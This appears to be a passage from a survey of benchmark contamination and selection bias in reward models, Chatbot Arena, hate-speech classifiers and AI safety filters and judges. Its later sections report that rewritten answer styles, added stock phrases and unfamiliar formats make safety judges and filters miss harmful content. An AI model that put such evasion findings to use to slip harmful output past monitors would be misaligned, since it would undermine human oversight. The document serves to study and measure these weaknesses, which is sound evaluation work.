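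How much overlap cleaning removed depends on whether matches are counted in the training data or in the benchmark. Cleaning reduced the number of training prompts in Skywork's data that the script matched to RewardBench from 5,402 to 445, or by 92%. But of the 673 RewardBench prompts with a match in the original data, about two thirds (460) still had one afterwards, so many of the deleted training prompts must have matched the same benchmark prompts. When Liu and colleagues also removed every remaining match, the scores were virtually identical.

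### A formatting test of the second Skywork series

Skywork published a second series of reward models in July 2025. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People labelled a small part of it, and language models and reward models labelled or filtered the rest. The best model had only 8 billion parameters but beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. They attribute this to the dataset's size and careful curation.

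Wang found gains on so many benchmarks at once hard to believe. The new flagship scored 96% on RM-Bench, where the previous best was 86%, and 89% on RMB, up from 74%. Nearly all the benchmarks had been public since October 2024 or earlier. Skywork had not released the new training data and, according to Wang, had no plans to at the time, so outsiders could not search it for test cases.

So Wang changed the test instead. In JudgeBench, a model must tell correct answers to difficult questions from incorrect ones. The 154 items in its knowledge section are based on multiple-choice questions, and each prompt ends by asking for the chosen letter to be repeated five times ("KKKKK" for option K). Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. The answers still named the chosen option once, so a model that judges their content should score about the same.

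| Reward model (all 8 billion parameters) | Original | Edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second series, Llama, 40 million pairs (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Second series, Llama, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Second series, Qwen3 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

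All five models lost points, so the edit probably made the task slightly harder. The repeated letters may make it easier to identify which option an answer gives. The flagship lost about eight points more than the other models did on average. It led the most similar model, the Llama model trained on 14 million fewer pairs, by 5.8 points on the original items but trailed it by 3.2 on the edited ones.

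With 154 items, these differences are uncertain. The flagship's score fell by a net 21 items and its relative's by 7, a gap of nine points with a standard error of roughly three to five points, depending on how many items each model gained as well as lost. Chance could explain this gap but probably doesn't. The flagship's higher starting score doesn't explain it either, because on the normal scale that fits the CIFAR-10 results, the flagship's score fell by 0.42 standard deviations and the other four models' scores fell by 0.14 to 0.16.

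Wang also devised the test after the scores had made him suspicious, and he picked the benchmark that surprised him most. The evidence would be stronger if he had chosen the edits before seeing any scores. He calls the design imperfect and says contamination is possible but not certain.

Even if the eight-point effect were real, its cause would be unclear. The flagship may have trained on JudgeBench items, or it could have learned the format from other questions with the same instruction, without seeing a test label. Testing it on new questions with the old instruction would help distinguish these explanations, because it should do unusually well on them if it had learned the format, but not if it had only memorised particular items.

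Wang also suspects that the underlying Llama model contributed, but his evidence for this is weaker. He writes that Skywork's Llama and Qwen3 models trained on the same pairs, and that the Llama model scored 13.4 points higher on RM-Bench. The Qwen3 model scored 82.6%, which puts the Llama model at 96%. That is the score of Skywork's flagship, which had trained on more pairs than the Qwen3 model.

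### Private tests in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks them to vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to test chatbots, not preference models, but picking the chatbot version with the most favourable votes inflates its score in the same way. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, uses the votes to test reward models too. Its benchmark, PPE, includes 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena and is one of those on which Skywork reports scores.

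Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model and scales them so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%.

Companies can test unreleased chatbots on Chatbot Arena under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous chatbots who had trained them. They counted 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. They also found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

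Chatbots do not always identify their developer correctly. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The three months also fell in the run-up to Meta's Llama 4, when Meta was probably doing more private testing relative to its rivals than usual. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider privately tested 27 variants before releasing a single public model, which ranked second. The provider could have picked the variant with the luckiest score, but the researchers could not tell whether it did because they had no access to the private scores.

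Llama 4 also had a different problem, because Meta entered a version that differed from the publicly downloadable one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. Fresh votes for the customised version would not have measured how good the downloadable one was.

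### How many points luck adds

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes the best. In their main simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average variant, though elsewhere the paper gives about 100 points for only ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

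The two sides were mostly measuring different things. Singh and colleagues approximate the winner's expected lead over the average of $N$ variants as

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\;\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

$\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard error of one score, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, the formula gives a lead of 17.7 points, entirely due to chance. The exact expected maximum is lower, about 14 points, and close to LMArena's figure.

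If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer of 50 will lead the average by about 47 points, of which 43 reflect real superiority and only 4 reflect luck, because the top scorer is then usually one of the better variants. The unsigned response *Feedback on Figure 7* makes this objection to the simulation and adds that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. Most of the simulated 50-point lead is therefore not an overestimate. The lead may still be unfair to companies that test only one variant, which is the other complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

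Luck inflates the top score more when each variant gets fewer votes. If a company tests 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one will score about 13 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, it will score about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the result shows how easily luck can change a model's rank where many models have similar scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so much of it may be a real difference in quality.

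### Fresh votes and Arena's rules

LMArena argues that the bias quickly disappears because users keep voting after a model's release. The speed depends on whether the old votes still count toward the score. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new, unbiased votes still leaves it 6.6 points too high. Reducing the error to about one point would take 27,000 new votes in total. If LMArena calculated the score from new votes alone, the selection bias would disappear immediately.

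In its reply, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, go further by applying a "preliminary" label to any model that collected votes before its release, however many variants the company tested. But they require only "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number. The rules also address the Llama 4 problem for models released early on Arena by requiring the company to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

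Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the variants each company tests at a small number, such as three at a time. The rules include neither change, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, keeps the same approach. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

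Publishing the private scores would let readers estimate how much luck contributed, but some bias would remain. According to *SOTA or Luck?*, sorting models by score favours models whose scores were raised by luck, even when nobody adds or withdraws models and each is tested only once.

### Learning what Arena users ask

Private tests also give companies data. Under an earlier version of LMArena's rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a company received its model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. Companies that run their own models can also record every prompt they receive. Singh and colleagues report that running three variants instead of one increased Cohere's share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%.

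Old prompts are useful because users repeat them, so new votes are not always on new prompts. In a sample of about 197,000 conversations, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The share rose to 9% when the researchers also counted prompts with nearly the same meaning, which they found by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text).

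To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model and tested them on ArenaHard, 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained with no Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5% of comparisons. The win rate was 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

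LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so the gain doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. The experiment also doesn't separate memorising prompts from giving better answers to the kinds of question that Arena users ask. Better answers would keep their advantage on new Arena prompts, so the Arena score would be accurate rather than optimistic, though distribution shift would make it a poor guide to other uses.

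Arena's prompts also change over time. The share in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Arena had stopped testing most older models regularly, so their scores partly reflect earlier prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change in prompts altered the final ranking of all four.

### When the same model teaches and judges

A score can be inflated even if the training data and the test share no text. This can happen when a developer trains a chatbot or reward model (the student) on data from a large language model, then uses the same language model, or a closely related one, as the judge. The student has learned the language model's preferences, and the judge may score it higher for them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and reports that every judge in its main experiment clearly favoured its own student.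 The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and was especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

Comparing two judges can reveal the problem. Suppose chatbot A learned from model X and chatbot B from model Y. A wins 60% of the time with X as the judge and 40% with Y. At least one judge must disagree with people, but only human labels can show which. If people split evenly, X overstates A's win rate by 10 points and Y overstates B's by 10. If people prefer A 60% of the time, X is right on average and Y overstates B's win rate by 20 points.

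Models label much of the data used to train reward models, so a benchmark can overstate a reward model's agreement with people if a related model labels the test. In Skywork's first dataset, ArmoRM chose the preferred answer in 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 in 10% and people in 17%. If a model related to ArmoRM labelled the test, the score would partly measure how well Skywork's models had learned to imitate ArmoRM. Searching for n-grams shared by the training and test data would not detect this bias, and a larger test with the same judge would reduce only random error.

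The ArenaHard experiment may have had this problem too, because Arena comparisons include many answers from OpenAI's chatbots. If such answers were in the training data, part of the higher win rate could come from GPT-4o's bias toward a familiar style.

### Which scores get audited

Finding an overlap is easier than measuring its effect. Skywork could retrain its models without the matching pairs because it had the training data. Wang did not have the training data for the second series, so he could find a sign of overfitting on 154 items but could not measure how much it had raised the published averages.

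Auditors also tend to investigate scores that look too good, which are more likely than most to be inflated. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 reward models have a standard deviation of two points, and their inflation varies independently by the same amount. The top scorer's inflation will then be about 3.5 points above the average model's. An auditor who checks only the top scorer could measure its inflation correctly and still badly overestimate the typical model's.

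Cases of overlap between training and test data are not independent either. In the 2025 Skywork paper, 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. One contaminated dataset could affect many of these models, so the same overlap in ten of them might count as only one finding.

Audits may miss the worst cases. The RewardBench team could find the overlap in Skywork's first dataset only because Skywork had published the dataset. Wang warns that developers who keep their data secret can exploit benchmarks with less risk of discovery, and that this puts more open developers at a disadvantage. He proposes that leaderboards show which models have public training data, and that some test data be kept secret.

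## Re-analyses of toxicity classifiers and safety filters

Auditors who can rerun a system can correct one mistake at a time and measure how much each one added to the score. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) did this in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* for two hate-speech classifiers whose reported results were nearly perfect. Both classifiers used a public collection of tweets that people had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, from 0 to 100.

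### Two hate-speech classifiers corrected step by step

Badjatiya and colleagues built the first classifier in 2017. They trained a neural network on labelled tweets to learn a list of numbers for each word, then trained a set of decision trees to classify each tweet by the average of its words' numbers. They cross-validated only the decision trees, so the network had already learned from the labels in every test fold. When Arango and colleagues trained the network on the training folds alone, macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

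Agrawal and Awekar (2018) trained a classifier on data in which hateful tweets were the minority, so they included each hateful tweet three times to balance the labels. They did this before splitting the data, which put copies of the same tweet in both the training and the test set. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and copied only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6. F1 fell by about 20 points each for racist and sexist tweets, but by only 5 for the others, which Agrawal and Awekar had not copied.

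| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar | Reason for the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 | – |
| Word features or copies made within the training data | 73.1 | 79.6 | No leakage |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 | No shared authorship |
| Tweets from another dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 | Distribution shift, including new authors |

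The last two rows treat racist and sexist tweets as a single label, so they are not directly comparable with the first two.

Arango and colleagues also calculate how well a classifier could score from duplicates alone. They assume that each hateful tweet appears three times, that half of the tweets are hateful after copying, and that a random 15% of the data becomes the test set. A trivial classifier calls a test tweet hateful if it also appears in the training set, and harmless otherwise. The probability that a hateful tweet has copies in both sets is $1-0.85^3-0.15^3$, or 38%, which they use as the classifier's recall. It never flags a harmless tweet, so its precision is 100% and its F1 for hateful tweets is 55. It calls the other 62% of hateful tweets harmless, so its F1 for harmless tweets is 76. The average of the two F1 scores is about 66.

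This calculation greatly understates the problem. Most of the hateful tweets outside the 38% have no copy in the test set, so they can't count as misses. The classifier misses a hateful test tweet only if the other two copies are also in the test set, and the probability of that is $0.15^2$, or about 2%. Its recall is therefore about 98% and its average F1 about 99, so a classifier that had learned nothing about hate speech could have beaten both of the published scores.

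### A dataset dominated by two authors

Arango and colleagues could still retrieve 14,949 of the tweets, of which 4,839 were hateful. One user wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 96% of the racist ones. Based on these percentages, a rule that only recognised these two users would have a macro F1 of about 84, although Arango and colleagues put it at 87.

They therefore put all of an author's tweets on the same side of the split, as grouped folds do for annotators. Macro F1 fell to 43.9 for the first classifier and 34.9 for the second. Part of the change comes from merging the two hateful labels and from a different mix of tweets. The published precision and recall imply that about half of the test tweets were hateful, compared with a third of the full dataset. Recall for hateful tweets, which avoids both problems, fell from about 57% to 15% for the first classifier and from about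 81% to 3.5% for the second.

Whether this drop counts as optimism depends on where the filter will be used. For the first classifier, 73.1 is a reasonable estimate if it will screen new tweets from the same 1,590 users, but far too high if it will be used on a site with millions of other users.

The low scores also reflect a real weakness in the training data. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class in the training set, which was possible only if both prolific authors were always in it. Most of the hateful tweets the classifiers trained on therefore came from two people. To fix this, Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second dataset. Macro F1 with no shared authors then rose to 78.4 and 75.8. But they added no harmless tweets from the second dataset, which now supplied nearly half of the hateful ones, so the classifiers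 could have scored well by recognising the source.

On the separate dataset in the last row of the table, this change raised macro F1 only from 47.5 to 51.6 for the first classifier and from 47.2 to 54.1 for the second. The second classifier's F1 for hateful tweets rose much more, from 21.6 to 62.3, but labeling every tweet hateful would have scored 59. Much of the drop in scores on that dataset probably comes from differences in topics and labels, which a better mix of authors doesn't remove.

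Later studies found the same problem with newer models. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed tests in which researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and applied it to another. Every type of model lost accuracy, including those based on the language model BERT, which lost 2 to 30 points of macro F1 in one set of experiments. The studies they reviewed usually traced the differences between datasets to search terms, topics, platforms and definitions of hate speech.

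Differing definitions are probably not the whole explanation. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025) trained models on six datasets, including the one Arango and colleagues used, and tested them on short, clear-cut examples. They judged each model by its own dataset's definition, but the models still performed much worse than on their original test sets. They conclude that the models had learned the data but not the intended concept.

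### Ten safety filters on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters that screen chatbot prompts, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that he can't prove it.

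Harmless requests made up 38% of the public prompts but 7% of the new ones. A filter that approved everything would therefore score about 32 points higher on the public set, even with no contamination.

Young's published totals make it possible to compare harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard classified 767 of all 935 harmful prompts correctly. It was right about 49 new prompts, at most ten of which were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts and between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The same calculation for five other filters gives these results:

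| Filter | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful prompts, public | Harmful prompts, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

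The different balance of harmful and harmless prompts explains essentially all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap but almost none of Qwen3Guard's. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap reflects mediocre accuracy on both sources. It correctly classified only about half of the harmful prompts from either source and about two thirds of the harmless ones.

Qwen3Guard's remaining gap of more than 50 points is far too large to be chance, since Young gives a margin of error of about eight points for the new prompts. But the new prompts may have been harder. Young acknowledges that they may be biased toward styles he expected to get past the filters, and they are worded differently from the public ones. Some labels are also debatable. For example, one new prompt he prints is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. The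 annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but a filter's makers may define harm differently.

LlamaGuard-3-8B did not do worse on the new prompts, so they were probably not harder for every filter. This suggests that Qwen3Guard had an advantage specifically on the public prompts. It may have been trained on those exact prompts, which would be contamination, or on similar ones, in which case the gap is distribution shift. As with Skywork's flagship reward model, testing on fresh prompts in the same style as the public ones would help distinguish the two.

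### Leaving topics and datasets out of training

Researchers who train a filter themselves can choose its training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one filter on a full dataset and another on the same data without four randomly chosen risk topics, then tested both on those topics. Leaving the topics out hardly changed F1 for violence, fraud or false information, but lowered it from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright violations.

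The dataset gives topics only to unsafe prompts, so a filter can't raise false alarms within a topic, and its F1 there depends entirely on recall. The drop therefore means the filter caught about 45% of the copyright prompts instead of 77%. Average F1 across the four topics fell by only six points, which hides the one serious failure. A filter that blocked everything would score 100 on every topic, so this kind of test also needs to check for false alarms on harmless prompts.

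A filter can still learn a dataset's style when one topic is left out of training, because the prompts on other topics come from the same source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on whole datasets left out of training. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. One classifier's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' own test sets, but 0.912 on the left-out datasets. It therefore ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.3% on the usual test sets.

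Even separate datasets can overlap. Islam and Surdeanu found that 10% of the test prompts in AEGIS 2.0, a public safety dataset, had a near-copy in the training data of another dataset, WildGuardMix. Near-copies can also make it hard to tell why a stricter split lowers a score. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack are withheld from training. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, so both the repeated text and the familiar attack types could have raised the score.

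*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) handles repeated text by keeping each prompt, its rewrites and its near-copies on the same side of the split. A developer could combine these methods to measure the causes separately. Suppose a filter scores 98% on a random split, 91% when near-copies stay together, 80% when she also withholds whole topics, and 72% when she withholds whole datasets. Near-copies then inflate the score by seven points, and the other 19 points of the drop come from distribution shift. She needs to train on the same number of prompts each time, or part of the drop could come from having less data.

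### Safety judges and the style of an answer

Researchers also use classifiers and language models as safety judges, which decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A judge may agree closely with people on one set of answers but rely on the style of those answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite 100 answers in three styles without changing their meaning. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels 99% to 100% of the time.

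Two of the styles made little difference to most judges, but the third made three of the four judges miss more harmful answers. Of the 50 harmful answers, the HarmBench judge missed 6 in the original style and 18 in the third. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6, though WildGuard's increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. LLaMA Guard missed one fewer harmful answer but raised three more false alarms.

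Sensitivity to the style of the rewritten answers, a form of distribution shift, is a more likely cause of the extra misses than memorisation. Some judges may have trained on the original answers, which were public. But rewriting an answer in any style should make it less familiar, and one style slightly improved all four judges' accuracy. Harder cases can't explain the extra misses, because the human labels stayed the same.

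In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models to judge an answer against a copy with an added stock phrase that had no bearing on safety. For one phrase, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the altered copy almost every time, while Command R Plus showed almost no preference. The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different chatbots, with the phrase changing win rates by at most 15 points. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more robust, so an agreement score can't replace this kind of test.

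The recent evidence is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on chatbot answers from adversarial testing. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only 50% to 60% of the time on average. Performance varied with the chatbot, the type of test and the subject. Changing the threshold didn't help, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

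However, people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. Suppose that judge flags 20% of all answers, and another judge is right about 55% of those and 98% of the rest. The second judge's overall accuracy is 89%, so it can do well on ordinary tests and still be almost useless on the flagged answers. The low scores are a good reason for caution when researchers count flagged answers as successful attacks, but they don't measure accuracy on all answers.

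Agreement was much higher in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which studied conversations with users who showed signs of delusion or distress. Krippendorff's alpha between three judges and people was 0.74 to 0.86 on its safety measures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement about empathy was only 0.17 to 0.57. The study did not vary the style of the answers, so it doesn't show that the high agreement on safety would hold if the style changed.

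Format affects a filter's scores, as style does. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, rewrote 1,000 safety cases as conversations and as logs of AI agents using tools, then trained a small filter on all the versions. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar formats or rules, while its scores on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed. The original filter therefore did poorly on those tests largely because of a gap in its training. The tests also contained different cases, so the low scores before the extra training can't be attributed to format alone.

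### Choosing a threshold on the test labels

A safety filter usually gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the filter block fewer harmless messages (false alarms) but let more harmful ones through (misses). If the developer picks the threshold that works best on the test labels, the winner's curse inflates the reported result.

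Suppose the test set has 20 harmful and 80 harmless messages, and the developer later collects 100 new messages of the same kind with the same balance:

| Threshold | Test misses | Test false alarms | Test F1 | New misses | New false alarms | New F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 14 | 0.67 | 4 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 | 5 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.77 | 7 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 3 | 0.65 | 9 | 4 | 0.63 |

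She picks a threshold of 0.6 and reports an F1 of 0.77. On the new messages, the filter has two more misses and two more false alarms, and F1 falls to 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 would have done slightly better there. With only 20 harmful messages, a few lucky scores near 0.6 were enough to make that threshold look best.

For a filter whose scores are unrelated to the labels, the expected overstatement has an exact formula. With $m$ harmful and $m$ harmless messages and a free choice of threshold, the best accuracy on the test labels exceeds 50% on average by

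$$\frac{1}{4m}\left(\frac{4^m}{\binom{2m}{m}}-1\right)$$

Choosing one threshold inflates the score of such a filter by 5.8 percentage points with 100 messages and 1.9 with 1,000, about as much as picking the best of five independent filters with fixed thresholds.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate validation data. One of Islam and Surdeanu's filters caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts in a test set, but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, which gave an F1 of about 67. A threshold chosen on validation data raised the F1 on the test set to 75. This improvement is probably real because the threshold was chosen without using the test labels.

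AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but other choices can still inflate it. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) looks for harmful prompts in the internal activity of a language model and picks the layer with the highest AUC on the evaluation labels. It argues that the resulting "selection optimism" is limited because AUC varies by less than 0.08 across the 24 layers. That limit is loose, because with 520 harmful and 520 harmless prompts and an AUC of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.01, so picking the best of 24 equally good layers would add at most about 0.02.

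Even a threshold chosen on separate data may not suit the messages that users send. On the new messages in the example, a threshold of 0.6 misses 35% of harmful messages and blocks 7.5% of harmless ones. If only 1% of 10,000 messages on a real site are harmful, the filter will catch 65 of them and raise about 740 false alarms. F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.14, although the filter's error rates on harmful and harmless messages are unchanged. Unfamiliar formats can also change the scores. Pham and colleagues report that for every public filter they tested, confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 points on average in at least one unfamiliar setting. The old threshold could therefore produce very different numbers of misses and false alarms.
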